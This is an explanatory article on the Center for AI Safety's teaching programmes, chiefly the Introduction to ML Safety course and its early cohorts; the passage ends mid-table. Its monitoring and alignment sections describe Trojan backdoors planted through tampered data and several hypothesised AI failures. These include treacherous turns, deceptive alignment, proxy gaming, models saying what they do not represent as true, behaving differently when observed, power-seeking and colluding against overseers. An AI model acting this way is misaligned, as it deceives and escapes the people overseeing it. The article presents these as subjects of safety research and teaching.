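# Courses, Textbook and Fellowships of the Center for AI Safety, 2022 to 2026

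## The Center for AI Safety and the gap it set out to fill

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Its director, the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022, the year Hendrycks completed his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. Many people outside the field know CAIS for a short public statement of May 2023 on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. According to the CAIS home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, more than 700 researchers and public figures signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Since 2022 CAIS has also created a technical course for people who work with machine learning, a textbook and online course for people who do not, and two fellowships for academics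 from other disciplines.

CAIS divides its work into research, field-building and advocacy. The research consists largely of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, and experiments on those models. For advocacy, CAIS staff advise governments, and a sister body, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. Field-building includes teaching and a computer cluster that CAIS lends to safety researchers free of charge. The cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers by the end of 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), a year-end issue of its newsletter. The previous year's review, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), explains that CAIS works in several areas at once because it considers neither research nor regulation sufficient alone, and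 believes both must come quickly because nobody knows how fast AI will advance.

### What AI safety covers

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. The harm may come from a malfunction, from misuse, or from a system pursuing a goal that nobody meant it to have. The subject ranges from everyday problems, such as a driverless car failing to recognise a stop sign in a blizzard, to the question of whether people could keep control of AI systems more capable than themselves.

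Most current AI is built with machine learning (ML), in which a model adjusts itself to a large body of examples instead of following rules written by programmers. The method works well, but developers can't be sure how a model will behave in situations unlike those examples. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, divided research on this problem into four areas, which CAIS has used ever since. Robustness is a model's ability to withstand unusual or hostile inputs. Monitoring means detecting hazards, such as a hidden function inside a model. Alignment concerns the goals a model pursues, and systemic safety concerns the environment in which people build and use it. CAIS calls the four areas together "ML safety".

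The organisation's later teaching covers more than that. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), the textbook that grew out of this work, treats safety as a problem for society as well as for engineers, and discusses competition between developers, failures inside organisations, and international treaties. A talk from the year before, *Surveying Safety Research Directions* (Hendrycks, 2023), had already outlined a similar range of topics, including machines replacing workers, AI that manipulates the public, weapons, and criminals who use AI to make bioweapons.

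Some of these dangers are existential risks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The word "permanent" matters in that definition. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but if civilisation recovered it would not count as an existential one; a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed no one. When CAIS launched its first course, Hendrycks and his colleagues listed several ways in which AI might lead to such an outcome, and said that they preferred to include too many rather than too few:

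- Weaponisation, the use of AI as a weapon or to make weapons.
- Proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on the measure its makers set while missing what they wanted.
- A treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop.
- Deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its makers' goals while they are training it.
- Value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes fixed for good.
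- Persuasive AI, which could manipulate people on a large scale.

Researchers disagree sharply about how likely any of this is, and that disagreement shaped the design of CAIS's first course.

### Why train researchers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) uses "field-building" to mean work that enlarges or equips the community of people who study AI safety. *CAIS Field Building* gives two reasons for a small organisation to spend money on this rather than on its own experiments: the problem is too large for any single laboratory, and courses and other resources can lower the practical barriers that newcomers face. Much safety research consists of work on existing models, so students need experience training models before they can contribute. Even with that experience, they may not know which safety problems are open.

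Hendrycks developed a more specific argument with Thomas Woodside in 2022, under the name "Pragmatic AI Safety". They thought the ML research community had the best record of solving technical problems in AI. It breaks a distant goal into small tasks, agrees on how to measure success, and lets hundreds of groups compete. Much of the older work on AI safety was mathematical and dealt with hypothetical future systems, so it gave those groups little to do. If safety problems could be framed as ordinary ML problems, a large and skilled workforce could start on them, and the main shortage would then be of instruction.

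This plan has a drawback that Hendrycks and Woodside themselves stressed. Safety and capability are hard to separate, because a model that understands the world better causes fewer accidents but can also do more. They therefore wanted safety researchers to show by measurement that a new method did not raise a model's general abilities along with its safety. That rule applies to published research and does not affect where students go to work. A programme that teaches machine learning to undergraduates may supply AI companies with ordinary engineers as well as the field with safety researchers. The case for training therefore depends on what the students do afterwards, which is much harder to observe than how many enrolled.

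### What a newcomer could find in early 2022

At the start of 2022, people who wanted to enter the field had to put together much of their education on their own. There were reading groups and lists of recommended posts and papers. On 28 March, an "AI safety starter pack" appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. There was one widely used course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, which Richard Ngo had designed around readings and discussion. A few people could get intensive training. In May, the organisers of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp were taking applications for a second round, to run in Berkeley from 15 August to 2 September.

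CAIS published its own account of the gap on 6 August 2022, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, when it released its Introduction to ML Safety course. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022), the forum names of Woodside, Hendrycks and Zhang, wrote that interest in the field was growing, but that researchers would make little progress until they understood existing work, which was very hard to do from a reading list alone. They called AGI Safety Fundamentals the best resource for a conceptual overview, but wrote that three things were still missing.

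One missing resource was an introduction to empirical safety research, in which researchers measure a fault in an actual model, change the model or its training, and measure again. According to TW123 and colleagues, no existing course set out to introduce students to this kind of research. Newcomers could learn the arguments for worrying about future AI systems without learning how to test current ones. CAIS's own course therefore left out research areas that had no experimental work yet, even if they seemed important.

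The available material also included no course with lectures and assignments as well as readings, the usual parts of a university course. The authors thought that universities would be more likely to adopt a course with all three. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, an earlier CAIS announcement, expressed doubt that any university then devoted multiple weeks to AI safety. Both statements are the impressions of people who were launching a course, and neither rests on a survey. The Berkeley bootcamp already offered hands-on teaching to future safety researchers who could attend in person. It is safer to say that a student with no connections had nowhere to find free lectures on empirical safety research with matching exercises.

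The authors gave most weight to the third gap. Most existing resources, they wrote, assumed a reader who was more open than average to the idea that AI poses an existential risk. But CAIS most wanted to recruit ML researchers, many of whom did not share that worry. Hendrycks had already faced this problem with *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In a 2022 post, he and Woodside explained that the paper addressed an academic audience, much of which would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. The paper therefore opens with hospitals, roads and military command centres, where a faulty model could kill people today. The post covered many of the same research areas for readers who wanted to know how each might reduce existential risk.

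The course had to serve both audiences. TW123 and colleagues mentioned possible existential hazards in the opening lecture, kept the full argument for the last of seven sections, and ended with an assignment that encouraged students to judge the arguments for themselves. The material in between covered topics that students could have more than one reason to learn, such as Trojans. An attacker who tampers with a model's training data can make the model behave normally until it receives a particular input, and then do what the attacker wants. Anyone who has to defend a computer system has reason to care about this, but TW123 and colleagues said they were mainly interested because they hoped that methods for finding Trojans would also find a model that was waiting to make a treacherous turn.

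A student could therefore reject the argument about extinction and still find the technical material useful. But a security engineer and a person who fears a treacherous turn may study the same method and would probably still rank the problems differently, and the course's choice of topics reflects the second person's worries.

Within two weeks of the release, two readers of the announcement asked for more than free material. One wanted a place to talk with others taking the course, and the other suggested a list where people could register for future taught versions. Two comments are slight evidence of demand, but CAIS was also planning taught versions, and Woodside replied that one would run at some universities that autumn.

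### The programmes from 2022 to 2026

The main programmes, in order of date, are these:

- June to August 2022: CAIS ran the ML Safety Scholars programme, nine weeks of paid online study for undergraduates, from 20 June to 19 August. The scholars tried out the new course before its general release.
- August 2022: CAIS made Introduction to ML Safety freely available online. In September it opened applications for an eight-week taught version.
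- February to August 2023: two online cohorts took the technical course. The first, as *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* records, ran from 20 February to 21 April.
- 2023: a dozen academic philosophers spent seven months on a research fellowship. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* gives its purpose as conceptual clarification, that is, making the ideas behind safety research more exact.
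- 2024: CAIS launched an online course based on its textbook, and in December the academic publisher Taylor & Francis brought out the book itself, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*.
- June to August 2026: the AI and Society Fellowship, for scholars of economics, law, international relations and neighbouring subjects, had its first round in San Francisco, with dates that the Center for AI Safety set at 1 June to 21 August.
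- October 2026: Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, announced a free introductory course on the teaching platform Coursera, a shortened and updated version of the textbook.

The three gaps of August 2022 explain the technical course and its cohorts, but not the textbook or the programmes for philosophers and economists, which served people who would never train a model. CAIS created these because it also believed, as Hendrycks states on its home page, that preventing extreme risks takes more than technical work. It therefore presented the textbook as the first comprehensive one that readers outside machine learning could follow.

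Most of the figures on what these programmes achieved come from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) itself. CAIS reported that the two cohorts of 2023 "onboarded" about 100 students, researchers and engineers, but not all of them necessarily finished the course. It counted 240 participants in the textbook course in 2024, and by November 2026 it claimed on its home page to have trained more than 1,000 "future AI safety leaders", a phrase that partly expresses a hope about what participants will do. The count of papers from the philosophy fellowship rose from 18 on the fellowship's own page to 21 at the end of 2023 and more than 25 in the 2026 call for applications. Such a rise is expected because academic papers take years to appear, so readers comparing these numbers need to know when CAIS made each count. CAIS also produced the formal estimates of value for money, publishing its models of the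 programmes' impact and cost-effectiveness in July 2023.

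## What the Introduction to ML Safety course taught, 2022

Introduction to ML Safety is a course on current research for people who can already train a neural network. Hendrycks worked on it for eight months before its release and recorded the lectures himself. On the front page of the course site, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) advises anyone without the background to start with part of an introductory machine-learning course from MIT, then take part of a deep-learning course from the University of Michigan or New York University.

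The lectures fall into seven parts. CAIS kept revising them after August 2022, and the table follows the January 2023 version of *Schedule*, the course calendar.

| Part | Lectures | Written work | Coding work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; Deep Learning Review (optional) | Deep-learning questions | Deep learning |
| Safety engineering | Risk Decomposition; Accident Models; Black Swans | Review questions | None |
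| Robustness | Adversarial Robustness; Black Swan Robustness | Review questions | Adversarial robustness |
| Monitoring | Anomaly Detection; Interpretable Uncertainty; Transparency; Trojans; Detecting Emergent Behavior | Review questions | Anomaly detection; Trojans |
| Alignment | Honest Models; Power Aversion (slides only); Machine Ethics | Promised in August 2022, not on the calendar | Machine ethics |
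| Systemic safety | ML for Improved Decision-Making; ML for Cyberdefense; Cooperative AI | None | None |
| Existential risk | X-Risk Overview; Possible Existential Hazards; Safety-Capabilities Balance; Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans; Review and Conclusion | Final review | None |

Three of the five coding exercises cover robustness and monitoring, where students can change a model and measure the effect on a score. The written notes lagged behind the videos. In one copy of the *Intro to ML Safety course notes*, volunteers had started notes for seven of the 22 lectures.

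*Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, the curriculum for the first students in summer 2022, covers all seven parts of the course in three weeks, after five weeks of general machine learning. For several research areas, students had to pick out the strongest and weakest reason for working on the area, and the strongest and weakest criticism. Someone who had helped design the course wrote under *Skill up in ML for AI safety*, a call for applicants to the 2023 round, that the course focused more on reading papers and understanding research than on engineering skills.

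### Background and safety engineering

The background part reviewed neural network components, training methods, and common datasets. Its two assignments let students check that they could follow the rest of the course.

Safety engineering, which CAIS called "hazard analysis" when it announced the course, borrows from industries that have long handled dangerous machinery. The three lectures cover ways of splitting a risk into parts, models of how accidents happen, and rare events with extreme effects. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide that applies these ideas to AI research, defines a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm". Risk then depends on the hazard and on how exposed and vulnerable people or systems are to it. A participant's notes, *summary of ml safety course*, give flu as an example, with the virus as the hazard, contact with carriers as exposure,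 and old age as a vulnerability.

Hendrycks used the components of risk to connect the four areas of ML safety. Alignment reduces hazards from the model's own goals, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. Systemic safety lowers risk more generally. After this part, a student could say which component of a risk a proposed research project was supposed to lower.

The division is useful for checking that a research programme has not forgotten something, but it does not sort every method into one place. An engineer from the oil and gas industry, who reviewed the course in *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, called the four concepts "rather fuzzy" and asked why a robust model would not also be aligned. By the course's definitions, a model that reliably pursued a bad goal under all conditions would be robust but misaligned. The reviewer's doubt about monitoring is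 harder to dismiss. Being exposed to a hazard usually means being in its presence, whereas monitoring mostly reveals a hazard that is already there, and reduces exposure only if somebody acts on the warning in time. Hendrycks and Woodside also admitted in a footnote that detecting lies, which they had put under alignment, fitted better under monitoring.

Methods borrowed from older industries apply only partly to advanced AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still follows the conventional stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, but one of its three classes of open problems covers mismatches between advanced AI and established frameworks.

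### Robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a photograph of a cat has changes too small for a person to notice, and a classifier (a model that assigns labels) confidently calls it something else. The course treats this as a contest with a budget. The attacker may change an input x by some amount δ, but by no more than a limit ε, and looks for the change that makes the model's loss L, its measure of error, as large as possible. In adversarial training, the defender adjusts the model's parameters θ so that even this worst-case loss stays small:

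minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Here y is the correct label, and the average runs over the training examples. Some methods also produce a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the model's answer stays the same for every input within a certain distance of a given one.

The budget makes the problem measurable, but real attackers don't have to stay within it. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks and his co-authors gave the example of a system that looks for copyrighted images. Someone can evade it by rotating the picture, which is easy to do but counts as a large change by the usual measure. They wanted researchers to study attacks that people can see, and attacks whose form the defender doesn't know beforehand.

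The Black Swan Robustness lecture deals with unusual inputs that nobody designed to deceive a model, such as a stop sign on a shirt or the side of a bus, or one that a traffic officer holds upside down. It covers sets of difficult test images and data augmentation, in which developers alter training images to make them more varied. One such method, PixMix, improved calibration, anomaly detection, and results on corrupted images and adversarial examples. In the coding assignment, students implemented several adversarial methods and could then measure how much accuracy a model lost under attack and try to recover some of it.

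The connection to existential risk is indirect. Hendrycks and Woodside expected that developers might train one AI system to maximise a score from another, which would stand in for human judgement. Any error in the second system that raised the score would benefit the first, much as it would benefit an attacker. Hendrycks and Woodside favoured images because attacks on images were much stronger than attacks on text, and so gave defenders a harder test.

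The reviewer was not convinced that rotating pictures would help align a future general AI. Woodside agreed, but replied that such work could give insight into what general robustness would need. He more firmly rejected the objection that a more robust classifier is simply a better one. Robust models at the time tended to be less accurate on ordinary images, so progress in robustness did not come automatically from progress in general ability. But a company might not want to accept that loss of accuracy.

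In autumn 2026 a seminar at Swarthmore College still has students reproduce a classical attack and evaluate a documented defence. It also covers attempts to copy a model or to find out whether a particular record was in its training data. Neither topic is on the 2023 calendar, so the subject now extends beyond the course's focus on misclassified images.

### Monitoring

Monitoring was the largest technical part, with five lectures and two coding assignments. It began with anomaly detection, in which a detector gives every input a score that should be high for inputs unlike the training data. One simple method uses a classifier's confidence. If the most likely label gets a low probability, the input is probably unfamiliar. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the model on examples of anomalies. The reviewer asked how this could work when nobody knows what future anomalies will look like,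 and Woodside answered that such a detector can also catch kinds that were not in its training examples. When the detector flags an input, a person can check it or the system can switch to a more cautious mode.

Students learned to compare anomaly detectors using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Suppose a detector scores four normal inputs at 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and three anomalies at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, it catches all three anomalies but gives a false alarm on one normal input. With a threshold of 0.75, it gives no false alarms but misses one anomaly. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs that trigger a false alarm, at every threshold.

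The area under that curve is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. In the example there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The anomalies at 0.8 and 0.9 each score higher than all four normal inputs, and the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

*PSA*, a forum post about such measures, explains that accuracy depends on the chosen threshold, so a good detector with a bad threshold can look worse than it is. AUROC avoids that problem but doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. If a million inputs include 100 anomalies, even a detector that catches 95 of them and raises false alarms on only 1% of normal inputs would give operators about 10,000 false alarms along with the 95 real ones. They would probably stop paying attention. The lecture therefore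 also covered other measures, including one based on precision, the share of alarms that are real.

Interpretable Uncertainty is about whether people can trust a model's stated confidence. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the predictions it makes at 70% confidence. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, a calibration gap of 0.20. To judge a whole model, researchers group its predictions by confidence and combine the gaps. If this model also made 100 predictions at 60% confidence and got 60 right, that group's gap would be zero, and the root-mean-square error over the two groups would be √((0.20² + 0²) / 2), or about 0.14.

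The lecture also covers the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct prediction counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The 100 predictions at 90%, of which 70 were correct, score (70 × 0.1² + 30 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.25. If the model had said 70% every time, it would have scored 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the calibration gap squared. The remaining 0.21 has nothing to do with calibration, and falls only if the model becomes more accurate or better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Hendrycks and Woodside advised safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration, because a more capable model can improve its score without becoming better calibrated. Temperature tuning, a common fix for miscalibration, softens all of a model's probabilities using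 the same constant and leaves its first choice unchanged.

After these two lectures, a student could build a detector, score it and correct an overconfident model. *Anomaly Detection*, a university lecture from spring 2026, still uses self-driving cars to explain why high accuracy is not enough when a system encounters something new.

Transparency tools are supposed to show how a model reaches its answers. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to how much it contributed to the model's decision. In feature visualisation, researchers generate an image that activates one component of the network as strongly as possible, to see what that component responds to. According to the lecture, many of these pictures are enjoyable to look at but explain little. Hendrycks and Woodside rated the area as highly important but hard to make progress in. Researchers had not met the field's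 own goals, such as finding a function that another person had planted in a model. This judgement was about the tools of 2022, before much of the present work on the internals of language models, so it may not apply to the field today.

The Trojans lecture covers functions that someone has planted in a model. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives the example of a face-recognition system that guards a building and works normally, except that it admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. A Trojan enters a model during training, often through tampered data, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness in a finished model. A defender can search for a pattern that pushes many different inputs towards the same wrong label, then remove the parts of the network that respond to it. The search works best if the defender knows roughly what kind of trigger to expect. Students practised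 detection in a coding assignment. A later taught version of the course required two of four coding assignments, but Trojan detection was no longer among the options.

The reviewer questioned CAIS's hope that this work would help to expose a deceptive model, and could not see how tampered data was relevant. Woodside replied that a Trojan is one way to make a model do a particular thing in a particular situation, which is perhaps similar to a treacherous turn. Trojans are a convenient stand-in because the researchers who plant them know what their detector should find. But Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that behaviour that arises by itself may be hidden in a very different way. Swarthmore College's 2026 syllabus still includes tampering with training data as a security problem, though its value as a model of deception is less certain.

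The last monitoring lecture, Detecting Emergent Behavior, covers abilities and habits that developers did not plan. As OpenAI's GPT-3 language models grew larger, they became able to do arithmetic without specific training in it. In one experiment, simulated organisms evolved to recognise when they were being observed and to "play dead" until the observation ended. The lecture also covers proxy gaming, as when an AI agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats, without finishing the race.

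One way to detect this is to compare the agent's choices with those of a trusted system. The reviewer thought that such a detector would only measure how badly the programmers had set the goal. Woodside pointed out that a better measure may exist but be impractical to use all the time. For instance, asking a large group of people about every action is slow, so developers use a model that predicts their answers. With a detector that flagged likely prediction errors, developers would know when to ask people instead.

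### Alignment

Alignment had fewer settled methods than robustness or monitoring, and CAIS changed the outline of the alignment section more than once. CAIS calls the section "Control" on the course's front page and lists lectures on value learning and intrasystem goals there, but the 2023 calendar has no separate lecture on either.

The lecture on honest models distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A model is truthful if its statements are true, and honest if they match what it represents internally as true. A model that has absorbed a popular misconception and repeats it is honest but untruthful. Hendrycks and Woodside preferred to work on honesty because making a model truthful also means giving it more knowledge, which raises its general abilities.

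The lecture drew its evidence from the language models of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, larger models did worse, though this result describes systems from around 2021 and is not a general law about size. In other experiments, researchers put models in situations that encouraged false answers and found signs that the models still represented the truth internally. This supports the distinction, since a model can apparently output something other than what it has represented. But Hendrycks and Woodside also reported objections that the situations were contrived and that the tools for reading a model's "beliefs" were very fragile.

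The Power Aversion lecture was supposed to cover ways of discouraging AI systems from gaining more power than a task requires. The concern that they might do so comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all find resources and survival useful. Hendrycks and Woodside suggested estimating how much power a task needs and penalising a system that acquires more. They also recorded the objections that no training could overcome such a general incentive and that armies and companies would not want to limit the power of their own systems. In 2022 only a handful of people were working on the problem. CAIS postponed the lecture to autumn 2022 and then to early 2023, and it does not appear in Class Central's *AI Safety*, a list of 22 recorded lectures from the course.

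The Machine Ethics lecture covered how a model could recognise moral considerations and act on them. Students learned about the ETHICS dataset, which tests models on scenarios about justice, virtue, duties, wellbeing and everyday morality, and Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games whose designers marked actions as morally good or bad. In those games, a second model called an "artificial conscience" steered an agent away from bad actions without lowering the agent's score. The lecture also introduced the moral parliament, in which delegates for different ethical theories influence each decision so that no single theory determines it. In the coding assignment, students used transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained to make ethical judgements.

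The reviewer saw little in these experiments beyond complicated pattern recognition on labelled data. That is a fair description of ETHICS, where a model only has to judge a scenario, but less so of Jiminy Cricket, where the agent has to act. The difference matters because, as *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* notes, knowing what is right doesn't guarantee doing it.

Many researchers wanted to train models on people's preferences between outputs, such as two summaries of a book. Hendrycks and Woodside instead favored lasting values, such as wellbeing and impartiality, which they thought would remain relevant if the world changed greatly. They thought training on preferences would mostly make models more capable, because people prefer smarter ones. Developers of later chatbots relied heavily on human preferences. The course's distinction between honesty and truthfulness has held up better than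 its emphasis on explicit moral theory.

### Systemic safety

This part is about using machine learning to make the world around AI safer. The first lecture covers decision-making, especially forecasting. Leaders in a crisis such as the Cuban Missile Crisis have to act quickly on poor information, and CAIS hoped AI forecasts might prevent a disastrous mistake. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside thought this was well beyond the models of the time. They also reported an objection that people who rely on forecasts may be less prepared for events nobody foresaw.

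ML for Cyberdefense covers detecting intruders and malicious programs, repairing faulty code automatically, and fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs to find what breaks it. The reviewer asked what this had to do with aligning AI. Woodside answered that a responsible developer's precautions are of little use if a reckless group steals the model. The course presented this work as a research direction, and in 2026 students at Swarthmore College are expected to use AI for intrusion detection, malware analysis and fuzzing in the laboratory, and to understand its limits.

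Cooperative AI draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. One example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will go for the hare, and once both hunt hares, neither gains by switching alone. The lecture is about how AI systems could help people and other systems get out of such situations. But agents that are good at cooperating may also be good at colluding against the people in charge of them. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore favoured a general disposition to help strangers, which is less useful to a closed group.

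With no assignments, this part gave students an acquaintance with three research areas but no practice in any of them.

### Existential risk

The last part returns to the reasons for the course. X-Risk Overview gives general arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and the next lecture describes specific ways it might happen. By January 2023 CAIS had added a lecture on natural selection. It covers whether populations of AI agents could meet the conditions for evolution, which are variation, inheritance and differences in success, and what might still lead them to cooperate.

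Safety-Capabilities Balance is the most practical of these lectures. It taught students to apply the rule that a safety method should not also raise a model's general abilities. The reviewer could not see why AUROC should count as a safety measure and accuracy as a capability measure. The reason is that researchers can often raise AUROC without changing accuracy, by extracting a better anomaly score from the same classifier. Woodside conceded that anomaly detection was somewhat more closely tied to general ability than adversarial robustness was.

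The reviewer mainly complained that this part relied on brief arguments and the opinions of famous people, without explaining step by step how a present-day system might lead to a catastrophe. Woodside replied that the part was still incomplete. The complaint matters because the final assignment encouraged students to evaluate the arguments themselves, and the 2022 lectures gave them better material for judging a detector than for judging the argument that AI could cause extinction.

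### What the course left out

CAIS left out research areas without experimental work partly because of its intended audience. Hendrycks explained in the Alignment Newsletter that he and his co-authors had avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* because research concerned only with AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics. He also thought researchers could often study the relevant problems better outside the simple simulated worlds that were popular for testing agents, which helps to explain why the course included many image classifiers.

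The other reason was that the wider ML community needed problems it could start on immediately. Hendrycks and Woodside set aside mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model whose own goal differs from the training goal, because they thought nobody could study it properly until AI advanced further. They also set aside attempts to make AI prefer reversible actions, because the available methods worked by keeping options open, which might encourage a system to seek power. Purely conceptual work on the nature of agents or goals fell outside the rule.

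Because of the rule, a student could finish most of the course without meeting mesa-optimisation, one of the main worries of people who feared a single misaligned AI. Hendrycks defended the general approach in his 2023 talk. He doubted that there was one solution to find, and preferred to reduce the overall risk through several kinds of research. But if that research is limited to problems that researchers can already measure, it will miss any danger they can't measure yet.

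The boundary was also moving while CAIS was building the course. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner, because it had learned a different goal from the intended one. This failure is close to the worry about mesa-optimisation, and a student can test it. A reader of the August announcement suggested adding the paper on this kind of failure, and a later taught version of the course included it as optional reading.

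## Who took the technical course, and what CAIS estimated it achieved, 2022 to 2023

The first people to take the technical course were undergraduates, and CAIS did not expect them to know any machine learning. ML Safety Scholars, a paid summer programme in 2022, taught them the prerequisites and the course together. Woodside, who managed the programme, described it in detail that November in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, reporting its dropout figures and admitting several mistakes.

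### ML Safety Scholars, summer 2022

CAIS put the programme together quickly. The organisers said in the comments under *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* that they had seen the need for it only a few weeks earlier. Applicants needed differential calculus, some linear algebra or statistics, and enough programming to pick up Python. The programme was online, and CAIS told applicants to expect to work 30 to 40 hours a week, because each week covered about three weeks of ordinary university lectures.

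The course spent its first two weeks on basic machine learning, using lectures and assignments from MIT. Weeks 3 to 5 covered deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, with material from the University of Michigan, New York University and the AI company Hugging Face. Weeks 6 to 8 covered CAIS's own course on ML safety. The optional final project that followed was planned for one week but took two. Students who completed everything received $4,500, and those who skipped the project received $4,000. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded these payments.

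More than 450 people applied and CAIS admitted just over 100. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 (about 40%) dropped out. Half of the graduates were in the first or second year of their degree, about half lived in the United States, and 78% were men. Two thirds had already read a book on AI safety, and 90% had had some contact with AI safety or effective altruism. CAIS had advertised the course on the effective altruism movement's forums and mailing lists. It had designed the course for sceptical researchers, but the first students were mostly young people who already knew the argument about extinction.

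The lectures were free for anyone to watch, so the programme had to offer more than the material. Teaching assistants held 16 office hours a week, spread across time zones, and most students used them. The weekly discussions worked less well. There were too few assistants to lead small groups, so students talked in unsupervised breakout rooms, where some found that nobody else had turned on a camera. Students much preferred an exercise Hendrycks suggested partway through, in which they summarised a research paper and named one real strength and one real weakness. Many said afterwards that they no longer found papers intimidating.

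The most common reasons for dropping out were personal, family or health problems (13 students) and wanting to spend the time on something else (12). Eight students found the work harder or longer than they had expected, eight had plagiarised, and four never handed in the first assignment. Students could give more than one reason. Applicants had ticked a box confirming that they had 30 to 40 hours a week free, but many later told Woodside that they had thought the figure was exaggerated.

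Women were much more likely than men to leave. Woodside estimated that their odds of dropping out (the number who left divided by the number who finished) were 5.5 times as high as men's, with an 80% confidence interval of 2.6 to 12. The more commonly reported 95% interval would run from roughly 1.7 to 18, so a real difference is likely, but its size is very uncertain. CAIS tested several other factors in the same analysis. Staff had to judge each student's gender themselves because they had no self-reported data for those who left.

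The reasons students left partly explain the difference between women and men. Personal, family or health problems contributed to the departure of 20% of the women and 9% of the men, and plagiarism contributed to the departure of 17% of the women and 5% of the men. Woodside thought more women would have stayed if staff had offered extensions openly and contacted students as soon as they fell behind.

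CAIS suspected 19 students of plagiarism, nearly one in five of those it had admitted. At least two appeared to have enrolled intending to copy every assignment and collect the money, and CAIS expelled them. Most cases seem to have been less calculated. Students who were struggling plagiarised more, and the programme began with a strict policy on late work but no detailed policy on copying. Woodside concluded that students who feel trapped will cheat, and recommended giving everyone some late days to use for any reason. CAIS relaxed the rules as the summer went on. It had planned to make students pass every assignment, but eventually let them miss two. Without that change, about six of the 63 would probably not have graduated in time.

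### What the graduates reported

In an anonymous survey at the end of the programme, 44 of the 63 graduates said it had made them see AI safety as a more important problem, and one said less important. CAIS had announced a range starting at 30 hours of work a week, but only 47% of graduates reported working more than that, and 78% reported working more than 20 hours.

Every graduate answered the survey, because CAIS withheld their final stipend until they confirmed they had. This avoided the common bias that arises when only enthusiasts reply, and because answers were anonymous, no one could lose their stipend for a critical one. But the survey left out the 41 people who dropped out, and they probably thought less of the programme than the graduates did. Forty-four graduates, or 70%, came to think AI safety more important. Among all 104 people who started, the share lies between 42%, if none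 of the dropouts came to the same view, and 82%, if all of them did.

Students who mostly read one side of a dispute may also move towards that side, even if it is the weaker one. Woodside thought the programme should have included more arguments against AI risk, and suggested adding a set of counterarguments by the researcher Katja Grace.

The survey is better evidence about the teaching. Most graduates (62%) called the deep-learning part "very useful", but it went too fast. Students fell behind and spent about two weeks on ML safety, the subject the programme was named after, instead of the planned three. Woodside advised future organisers to drop the general machine-learning part and use the time for deep learning.

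Most graduates said they would not have taken part without the stipend, which suggests that it brought in people who needed to earn money over the summer. Five said money was their main motive. The stipend probably also encouraged some of the plagiarism, but Woodside still considered it worth offering.

None of this shows whether the programme produced safety researchers. CAIS planned to survey the students in spring 2023 about what they were doing, which Woodside called the "real test". It does not appear to have published any results, or a count of graduates who went on to work in the field. The remaining evidence is a set of anonymous comments from the end of the summer, including one from a student who was planning a reading group on ML safety at their university. CAIS did not repeat the programme in 2023.

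### The eight-week cohorts

In autumn 2022 CAIS replaced ML Safety Scholars with a much smaller commitment, which it called an "abridged version". This kept only the ML safety part and required applicants to know deep learning already. It had an introductory track for people new to the subject and an advanced track for people who knew the arguments about existential risk and wanted to start on research. CAIS ran two more rounds in 2023, one in spring and another that, according to its *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* (2023), ran from 12 June to 14 August.

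| Round | Hours a week | Stipend on completion |
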